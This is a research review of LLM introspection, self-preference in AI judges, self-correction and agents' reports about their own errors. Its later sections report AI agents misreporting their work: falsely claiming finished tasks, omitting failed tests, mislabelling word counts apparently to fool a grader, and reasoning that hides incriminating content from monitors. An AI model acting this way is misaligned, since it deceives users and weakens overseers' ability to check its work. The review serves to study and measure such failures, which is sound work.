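*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) objects to this test. Llama may predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o can because GPT-4o is a very different model. Similarly, a woman who predicts her own choices better than a stranger does may have no special insight if her identical twin predicts them just as well.

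Researchers tested 21 open models without training them for the task. They measured which of two sentences a model's own probabilities favoured, then asked the model which was better English. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. They found no such advantage, either for grammar or for choosing the next word. The models often gave the right answer about grammar, but the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded .25.

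This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' result, because their models also predicted themselves poorly before training. But it leaves open how much of the models' advantage after training came from private information and how much from similarity. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports both explanations. Trained models explained their own internal calculations better than other models could, even when the other models were more capable, but the other models did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made the same comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

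Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lightweight definition, under which an accurate report counts if the state it describes helped to cause it. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote a sentence and correctly inferred from it the model's own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token.

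Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like taking a sleeping woman's temperature and showing her the thermometer when she wakes. She can then say whether she has a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer. Under their stricter definition, a model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation.

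In the paper's experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote sentences at different temperatures and then judged the setting. The models nearly always said "high" after writing a sentence they had been asked to make crazy, and "low" after a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, but neither kind of judgement was better than chance, so the comparison can't show whether models have an advantage in judging themselves. Software normally applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities, so there may have been no internal signal to find. The paper's definition is more useful than its experiment because it matches what a user needs to know, which is whether asking the model adds anything to an easy outside check.

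### Describing habits learned in training

According to Song and colleagues' study of grammar, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in a particular way, such as writing insecure code, and then asked the models about themselves. A model might answer, "The code I write is insecure," although its training had included only examples of the behaviour, not descriptions of it.

This looks more like an admission of error than predicting the second letter of an answer does. But Song and colleagues suggest that the models' original training text may already have linked insecure code with descriptions of people or programs that write it. The result also does not meet Binder and colleagues' standard if another model, shown the same code and told that a programmer wrote it, could say that the programmer writes insecure code.

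Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models reported those weights accurately, which is harder to explain by associations in older text, because that text can't have linked the examples to the random numbers. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training instead of observing their choices as they made them.

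Such reports describe general habits. A developer who learns that a model's code tends to be insecure has good reason to inspect all of it, but doesn't know which lines are insecure. A model could also report a habit accurately but fail to detect when its output departs from that habit.

### Inserting a concept into the network

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find the pattern of activations that represents a concept such as bread, then add it to the model's activations while the model processes unrelated text. Because they know what they added, they can check the model's report against it.

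Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had presented the work in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought", and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own words.

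Claude Opus 4.1 detected injections in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. A model's claim to detect an injection therefore has a high likelihood ratio, between 6 and 7 even if the true false-alarm rate is as high as 3%. A denial is weak evidence that there was no injection. If the model denies an injection in the other 80% of trials, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

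These figures depend on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. The answer suggested awareness of the injected concept in only two of the 50 injection trials.

In the experiment closest to error reporting, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model's answers apparently drew on some trace of what it had been about to write. Such a trace could help it detect a slip, where the output differs from the plan, but not an error in the plan itself.

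### Replications and the problem of false alarms

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Both were much worse at naming the concept, with success rates of at most 14% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

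Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably detect what it is, so they guess. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour. A model's report that something is wrong may therefore be informative even when its explanation is invented.

Injections also made Qwen more willing to say yes to absurd questions. At one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed more often that it had received an injection itself. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received one, so its claims about itself at those layers are poor evidence of self-monitoring.

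*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how models become able to detect injections into their internal state. Before Google trained Gemma 3 27B as an assistant, the model reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Another model first became able to tell the difference when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Later training may also hide some of this ability. Removing the internal pattern associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

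If the chance of injection is initially put at 50%, a denial from the ordinary Gemma lowers it to 47%, while a denial from the altered model lowers it to 28%. The researchers suspect that training had taught Gemma to deny having thoughts at all. If so, its trained answers about its character were overriding information in its network. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found signs of detection in models' output probabilities, which may reveal more than their answers.

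The most serious criticism is that models may report an injection in response to any irregularity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. They then had the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen usually chose "no manipulation".

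Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection requires information from inside the network. They doubt that the model represents its own state as such, since a simple rule that printed a warning whenever activations were unusually large could detect injections equally well. That distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to check a model's work, because a warning can be useful even if the model doesn't represent its own state.

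An injected pattern is an anomaly in the model's internal state, but a wrong answer may not be. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Chi and colleagues suggesting that a model's internal state looks the same whether it recalls a false fact or a true one. A model could therefore be very good at noticing injections and still fail to notice that it has recalled the wrong date.

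### Private information about being right

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested self-reports of ability more directly in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and it was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same prediction about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked as well. This makes the near tie weaker evidence that Llama has no special insight into its own ability.

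When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. Qwen knew more of the facts, which helped more than having written the answer. Xiao and colleagues also trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, and it predicted their successes better than predictors that were each trained on one model's record. A good record of past performance was therefore more useful than any self-knowledge the researchers could find.

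Ashuach and colleagues argue that such comparisons can hide private information because models tend to get the same questions right. In their tests, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so either model could predict the other's success fairly well from its own. Private information would show only on the questions where only one model was right.

Researchers trained simple programs to predict a model's success on a question from either its own activations or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, they gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics. The factual advantage grew in later layers, as expected if it came from the model searching its own memory. This advantage may overstate how much private information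 the model has, because the two models had opposite results on these questions, so any information about the other model's own success would mislead the program.

Ashuach and colleagues' finding is evidence that a model's network contains some private information about whether it knows a fact. But they read the activations directly and never asked for a self-estimate, so the finding doesn't show that the model uses this information when someone asks how sure it is. The small models that Yang and colleagues trained to assess themselves made decisions that followed their own success rates more closely than another model's. But the researchers didn't train another model on the same record of successes and failures, so the small models may have learned from that record which problems they tend to fail.

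## How AI systems judge work they have produced

Having people mark thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model instead. Researchers call such a model an LLM (large language model) judge. It may pick the better of two answers (pairwise comparison) or give a single answer a mark, for example from 1 to 7 (direct scoring). Developers use these judgments to rank models, train new ones and have a model improve its own drafts.

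AI models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, or whichever answer comes first, regardless of quality. Researchers can cancel the effect of order by asking twice and swapping the answers. Self-preference is harder to deal with. A model judging an answer it wrote in another conversation may give it a higher mark than its quality deserves.

### Removing real differences in quality

Some experiments ask a model whether its own text is better than another model's. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) objects that a strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better.

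One remedy is to have both models judge the same pairs of texts. If models A and B cared only about quality and agreed about it, then:

$$P_A(\text{A's text wins}) + P_B(\text{B's text wins}) = 1$$

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, judge the same pairs of texts, with one text in each pair written by A and the other by B. If they agree on quality and A picks its own text 70% of the time, B should pick its own 30% of the time. If B picks its own 50% of the time, the two rates add up to 120%, and agreed quality can't explain the extra 20 percentage points. The total doesn't show which judge is biased, however, and it would also exceed 100% if the judges had different tastes and each wrote the kind of text it rates highly.

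Another remedy is to use questions with an answer key. Suppose a judge prefers its own answer in 70 of 100 comparisons, and according to the key, its answer was better in 60 of those 70. Only the other 10 can be harmful self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) took this approach. According to a later paper, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026), it found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but largely because those answers were better.

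Even the 10 wrong verdicts may not be favouritism, because a judge is most likely to misjudge the questions that it also found hard to answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares the judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for wrong answers from a model of similar ability:

$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average of } [s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{other model's wrong answer})]$$

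If an AI judge wrongly prefers its own answer on 40 of 100 hard questions, and wrongly prefers another model's answer on 36 of the same 100, only 4 of the 40 errors reflect self-preference. The rest reflect the ordinary difficulty of marking hard questions. Chae and colleagues report a similar split in real data, with about 90% of measured self-preference coming from the judges' uncertainty.

This baseline may subtract too much if the judge also favours models that resemble it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether judges favour models from their own family, cites evidence that judges prefer functionally similar models. The baseline may also subtract too little, because a judge that works out the answer again and repeats its mistake will prefer its own wrong answer to somebody else's, even if it cannot identify who wrote either.

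### The 2024 experiments on self-recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own texts because they recognise them. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 2, which are all old models now. The models summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which also contained summaries written by people. The researchers then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked either which was better or which it had written.

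The researchers showed the models each pair of summaries in both orders and averaged the probabilities that the models gave to the two options, because the models' preferences often depended on the order. When the researchers swapped the summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models did better than chance overall, but Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. When GPT-4 saw a single summary and was asked whether it had written it, it nearly always leaned towards "no", even for its own work. Its confidence was therefore badly calibrated, although it still separated GPT-4's own summaries from others to some extent.

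The models also preferred their own summaries. For each pair of models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 1, so agreement about quality couldn't account for all of the preference. To test whether changing self-recognition would also change self-preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a small set of examples) to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both reached more than 90% accuracy. Across versions of the models, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition, even when the researchers trained them on one collection of articles and tested them on the other.

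Panickssery and colleagues checked two other explanations. One was that the models might have had good reason to prefer their own summaries because fine-tuning had improved them, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before fine-tuning, giving the new ones an average score of 0.46. The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking a summary by its length or number of vowels. These models fell on the same line, so fine-tuning itself did not seem to produce the relationship.

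A model that has learned from hundreds of examples to choose its own summary may also keep choosing it when the question changes to which summary is better. It would then show more self-preference out of habit, not because recognizing a text makes it seem better. This possibility is harder to exclude because the control versions had learned other habits. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference.

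### Familiar wording

A judge could also favour its own texts without recognising them, simply because they are worded as it expects. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is low when a model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. A model's own texts usually have low perplexity for it because it wrote them by choosing tokens to which it gave high probability. Chae and colleagues report that Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that judges favour texts with lower perplexity, and attribute self-preference to the familiarity of such texts.

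AI judges may favour their own text because its wording is predictable to them, just as people may like their own disguised voice or handwriting because it feels familiar. This explanation can be tested in a similar way. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should favour another author's text just as much when the wording is equally predictable, whereas a judge that relies on recognition should favour only texts it takes to be its own. The two causes are difficult to separate in ordinary writing, because a model that can estimate a text's predictability could use that estimate to guess whether it wrote the text.

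If an AI judge favors its own work because the wording is familiar, rather than because it recognizes the work as its own, hiding the author's name won't remove the bias. Replacing the judge with a closely related model could also leave much of the bias in place, because models trained on similar text may find the same wording predictable.

### Judging without style or labels

Chae and colleagues tried to remove style altogether. They gave ten current models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. In each of 30 runs, every model selected the 20 sentences it judged would work best together, without writing the story. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The selections were not labelled with the model that had made them.

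The selections still differed enough between the ten models that a simple program could correctly identify a selection's source about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also put Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 and the smaller Qwen model scored their own selections well below the others.

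The researchers isolated self-preference with a statistical model that removed the effects of each judge's general severity and the general quality of each model's selections. They also left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

That result is about the average, and biases in opposite directions can average to zero. When the researchers included all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, they again found no significant average effect, but the judges differed considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on which quality they were scoring. A developer who uses only one judge therefore can't infer from the average that it is neutral.

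Chae and colleagues consider the result evidence against familiarity as an explanation, since each model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But all the models chose from the same prewritten sentences, so the wording was no more typical of one model than another. The experiment is a better test of whether a judge favours familiar choices than of whether it favours familiar wording. It is also weak evidence against Panickssery and colleagues' theory, which gives no reason to expect a judge to favour its own work without recognising it. A program could identify each model's selections, but the judges may not have recognised their own.

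### Telling a judge who wrote the text

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judge whose selection it was scoring, so it didn't need to recognise its own. For each judge, they paired one of its own selections with one of another model's that it had given nearly the same score in the first experiment. They then showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as another language model's, so half of the labels were false.

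| Who made the selection | Average score with "own" label | Average score with "another model" label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points whether or not it was true. The two rows are almost identical because the researchers matched the selections on the judge's own earlier scores. The matching makes the label's effect easy to see, but it would also have removed any preference judges have for their own unlabelled work, so the table can't show whether they have one.

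The researchers compared each judge's labelled scores with its earlier scores for the same selections. Calling a selection the judge's own raised scores for eight of the ten judges, made no reliable difference for GPT-5.5, and lowered scores for Llama 4 Maverick. Attributing the selection to another model lowered scores for eight judges and made no reliable difference for Claude Opus 4.7 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Opus and GPT-5.5 each responded almost entirely to one label. The "own" label raised Opus's scores by 0.28 points, and the other label lowered GPT-5.5's by 0.34 points.

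Using the labels "your own" and "another language model" instead of brand names avoids a problem in earlier work. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues, with three commercial models as judges, in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. With such labels, Claude can seem to favour its own work and Gemini to underrate its own, when both may just be responding to the names' reputations. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier swapped the labels on summaries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name on one collection of articles, but there was no clear effect on the other collection or for Llama 2.

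Labeling work as the judge's own can lower some scores while raising others. Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, an "own" label raised scores for novelty by 0.24 points and overall scores by 0.20, but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12. The judges may have associated work by an AI model with some strengths and weaknesses, but this can't be the whole explanation, because both labels named a language model.

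Huntley's subjects rated their handwriting more moderately once they fully recognised it. Most of these models rated their work less moderately when told outright that it was theirs. The effect of the other label is closer to that in experiments where people rejected many of their own arguments after researchers attributed them to somebody else.

### When the text stands in the model's own turn

Chat software marks each turn as the user's or the model's, so text in an earlier model turn is identified as the model's own without a label such as "you wrote this". Researchers can therefore change a text's apparent author by moving it between a user turn and a model turn. They can also put somebody else's text in the model's turn.

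Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when the same answer came from the user. The study measured confidence rather than quality ratings, but the difference is in the same direction as the effect of labels.

People often confuse the situations in this table, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the others:

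| Situation | Effect on the judgement |
|---|---|
| An unlabelled text in the model's own style | Higher ratings in the 2024 experiments, though later work attributes much of such preference to quality and difficulty |
| An unlabelled selection without the model's wording | No change on average, but large differences between judges |
| A label says that the work is the model's own | Higher ratings from most models, even if the label is false |
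| A label says that another model did the work | Lower ratings from most models, even if the label is false |
| An answer stands in the model's own earlier turn | Higher confidence that the answer is right |

The remedies also differ. A developer can easily remove a label or move a draft into the user's turn, but removing style requires having the text rewritten, which may change its quality.

He could also have several models from different companies judge each answer and average their scores. This reduces the influence of any one model's self-preference, but not of biases that the models share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's description of itself, but people's ratings of the same behaviour did not. The judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation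 of .87 with answer length, compared with .44 for people's ratings. A panel of AI judges can therefore appear to confirm what a model says about itself when human readers would not.

### Correcting one's own work

A biased mark does more damage when the model uses it to decide what to revise. In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, criticises it and writes a new version, often several times. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues in which this process amplified self-preference. A model that overrates its own work can leave errors in place and mistake unhelpful changes for improvements.

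*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse after they reviewed them. The paper also objected that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, but a user who needs the model's help doesn't have those answers.

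A simple calculation shows how a review can do harm even if it fixes some errors. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - a)f - as$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When it reviews its answers, it corrects 5 of the 20 wrong ones but makes 8 of the 80 right ones wrong, so it ends up with 77. The review raises its score only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than four times the share of right answers it makes wrong. For a model that starts with 95 right answers, the first share must be more than 19 times the second. Better models therefore have to be much more selective about what they change, and instructions such as "find the mistake in your answer" push them to change more.

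Models may also miss errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's text, which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls a "self-correction blind spot". A model with this blind spot has the knowledge to correct the error, because it does so when the error comes from someone else. Training could explain the gap without anything like self-esteem, since a model that has learned from polished, error-free replies has seen many examples of an assistant correcting a user and few of an assistant interrupting itself to say that its last step was wrong.

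If that is the cause, training that rewards only the final answer should help, because a model then benefits from revisiting a bad step. Developers train reasoning models this way, but that doesn't guarantee the models will judge finished work well. The recent models in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiments greatly overestimated how often finished work was correct, even though the work didn't appear in their own turn of the conversation.

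Outside feedback helps partly because it shows the model which answers to leave alone. Suppose the model with 80 right answers is writing programs, and tests pass all 80 correct programs and fail 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The model revises only those 16 and, as before, fixes a quarter of them. It now has 84 correct programs instead of 77, although it is no better at repairing code. The tests may also show which input caused a failure, making the error easier to find.

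Running tests helps a model judge its own code only as far as the tests provide information the model didn't already have. If a model misreads an instruction to sort a list from highest to lowest, and bases both the program and the tests on that misreading, the program will pass. A model's own tests can catch slips, such as a misspelt variable, but they may share its misunderstandings. Tests from the user, a compiler's error message or the result of a real measurement are better evidence, because the model's beliefs did not determine what they would show.

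### Claude's ratings of its own research role

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as the AI "leading", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

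In August, Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D work at AL4, the level at which Claude leads the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on its own models' ratings of internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

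The experiments on self-preference don't show whether this risk would raise or lower the figure. They tested how judges rate the quality of work, whereas the index depends on a judgement of who did most of it. A judge that favours its own work might give Claude too much credit. But a model can also tend not to identify work as its own, as GPT-4 did when shown its own summaries. Anthropic can't solve the problem by hiding the author, because the judge has to rate the author's role.

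Incomplete records may be a larger source of error. Software can log everything an agent does, but a researcher who thinks of an experiment on her way home may leave only a one-line message. A human rater who saw only these records would also give Claude too much credit.

Small errors in distinguishing collaborating from leading could change the result substantially. Suppose that in August, Claude actually led 15% of the work and collaborated on another 75%. If the judge correctly identified all the work Claude led, but also rated 15% of the collaborative work as AL4, the index would be 26%.

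The February figure limits how much of the rise this explanation can account for. If half of the work was already collaborative in February, a judge with the same error rate would have reported at least 7.5% at AL4, not less than 1%. The judge's error rate must then have been below 2%, which would add only about 1.5 points in August. If just 5% of the work was collaborative in February, a judge with the higher error rate could have reported less than 1% in February and 26% in August. The judge's errors therefore explain less of the rise if AI collaboration was already common in February, assuming the ratings and the records worked the same way in both months.

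METR has since examined Anthropic's progress from the outside, using internal data and interviews with staff between August and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them. This is compatible with the index, since people supervise work at AL4 and three quarters of the work is below that level. METR's estimate supports the general direction of the index but does not confirm the 26%, because it concerns the rate of progress rather than the share of work that Claude leads.

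Replacing Claude's ratings with a quick poll of researchers would not make the index more reliable. The same review discusses informal polls in which company staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

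Anthropic's own reports can also err on the low side. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published review.

To check the index directly, people and another company's model could rate a random sample of the same records. Researchers could also replace Claude's name with another model's in some records and see whether Claude's ratings change. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its own employees have. With that access, the evaluators could also interview the staff behind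 a sample of tasks to find out how much of the work was never recorded.

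## What AI systems say about their own errors

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files, usually ends its work with a short report. Many users read only that report. Suppose an agent writes "I fixed the login bug and all the tests pass", but the login page is still broken. The agent may have run tests that missed the bug, seen a test fail and left that out, or never run any tests. An agent can also apologise for a mistake it never made, such as when the login page works but the user insists that it doesn't.

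A user can't tell from the wording whether an agent overlooked a bug or saw a failed test and didn't mention it. Better tests help with the first problem but not the second.

### Telling the failures apart

| Failure | What the agent did | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected error | Missed the problem | The work is wrong, and neither the agent's reasoning nor its answers to later questions show any sign that it noticed |
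| Omitted error | Noticed the problem and left it out | Its reasoning mentions the problem, but its report doesn't |
| False completion claim | Claimed work it hadn't done | The log contains no such action |
| Unwarranted admission | Retracted correct work after an objection | An independent check finds that the work was right |

Logs are the best evidence that a model has falsely claimed to complete a task, because software records each command regardless of what the model writes about it. They are less useful for determining whether the model missed an error or noticed it and didn't report it. If one failed test appears in the middle of 5,000 lines of output, the log shows that the model could have seen the failure, but not whether it did.

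Some errors don't appear in a log. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 tends to overestimate the novelty of small variations on existing work. A researcher who asks the model whether her idea is new may get a wrong answer that involves no concealment.

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers can show what it noticed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a user who asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that its counts "may not be exact". It then put a word count after each sentence of the letter. In the published English text, the first three sentences have 11, 19 and 20 words, but the model labelled them 12, 18 and 12.

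OpenAI interprets the word-count labels as an attempt to trick whoever graded the letter. The published part of the model's reasoning includes a doubt that was left out of the letter, but no plan to deceive anyone. A model that had seen many texts with word counts in brackets might add them out of habit.

Reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, says that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time in reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When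 OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Reasoning that doesn't mention an error is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't notice the error.

Users can also question the agent further. If it says "all done" but answers "two failed" when someone asks how many tests failed, the information was available to it. But it may have noticed the failures only after the question prompted it to check. A pointed question can also produce a false admission, so a researcher should ask the same question about work that contains no errors and see how often the agent reports one anyway.

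Measurements inside the network do not depend on what a model writes. But the research on models' internal states suggested that a false fact may look the same inside the network as a true one, so such measurements are more likely to reveal something the model left out than an error it did not detect.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's work on confessions, published in December 2025, tries to make models disclose what their answers leave out. After the model has answered, a separate instruction asks for a report with three parts:

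1. A list of everything the answer should have done, including requirements that the user only implied.
2. An analysis of whether the answer met each requirement.
3. A list of uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

During training, a second model scores this confession for completeness and accuracy. The answer gets a separate reward for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, which the confession cannot change. A model that cheated on a test and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got for cheating and gets more for admitting it.

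The second model usually lacks the information to determine whether the answer broke a rule. If developers could always tell, they could penalise the violation directly and wouldn't need a confession. OpenAI thinks the method works anyway because a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a consistent false one. That is plausible when the evidence is visible in the text, as with the word counts. It is less convincing when a confession includes a claim that the model considered and rejected an alternative, since a judge has little to check.

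OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's wording, this seems to be a share of all runs, not of the runs with a violation. The share of violations that the model disclosed then depends on how often it committed one:

$$\text{share disclosed} = 1 - \frac{0.044}{\text{share of runs with a violation}}$$

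The 4.4% is the share of all runs that contained an undisclosed violation, so it doesn't mean that the model disclosed 95.6% of its violations. If half of the runs contained a violation, the model disclosed 91% of them. If only a tenth did, it disclosed 56%. The tests were meant to provoke violations, so the higher figure is probably closer to the true rate.

False confessions matter more in everyday use, where violations are rarer. Suppose 20 answers in 1,000 break an instruction, and the model confesses to 18 of them but also falsely confesses to 5% of the other 980. Of its 67 confessions, 49 will be false. A company could still use the confessions to decide which answers to check, but not to count how often the model breaks instructions.

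According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. If so, confession training deals with omitted errors and false claims but does little about errors the model doesn't notice. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept because it used little data and computing power. Both the figures and the explanation of the misses come from OpenAI itself.

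The method also depends on developers not penalising answers because of what the model confesses. Such penalties would give the model an incentive to confess less honestly. Developers can still use confessions to find and repair faulty training tasks.

### Claims of finished work

OpenAI ran two tests of false reporting on GPT-6 Astra. In the first, the model worked on coding tasks, and OpenAI counted how often its final message was misleading, for example by reporting an action it hadn't completed, a check it hadn't made, or work supposedly still going on in the background. In the second, OpenAI asked the model a question that would normally need a web search, but the search tool didn't work. The model failed if its final message didn't acknowledge that the tool hadn't worked.

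OpenAI later ran slightly updated versions on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The table shows how many times higher the older model's failure rate was when both used maximum reasoning.

| Newer model | Older model | Misleading coding report | Broken search tool not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (original tests) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 times | 10 times |
| GPT-6 Sol (updated tests) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly 8 times | Nearly 16 times |
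| GPT-6 Luna (updated tests) | GPT-5.6 Luna | More than 3 times | Nearly 3 times |

These ratios are more useful than the underlying rates, because OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it. Both old and new models should therefore give ordinary users fewer false reports than they gave in the tests.

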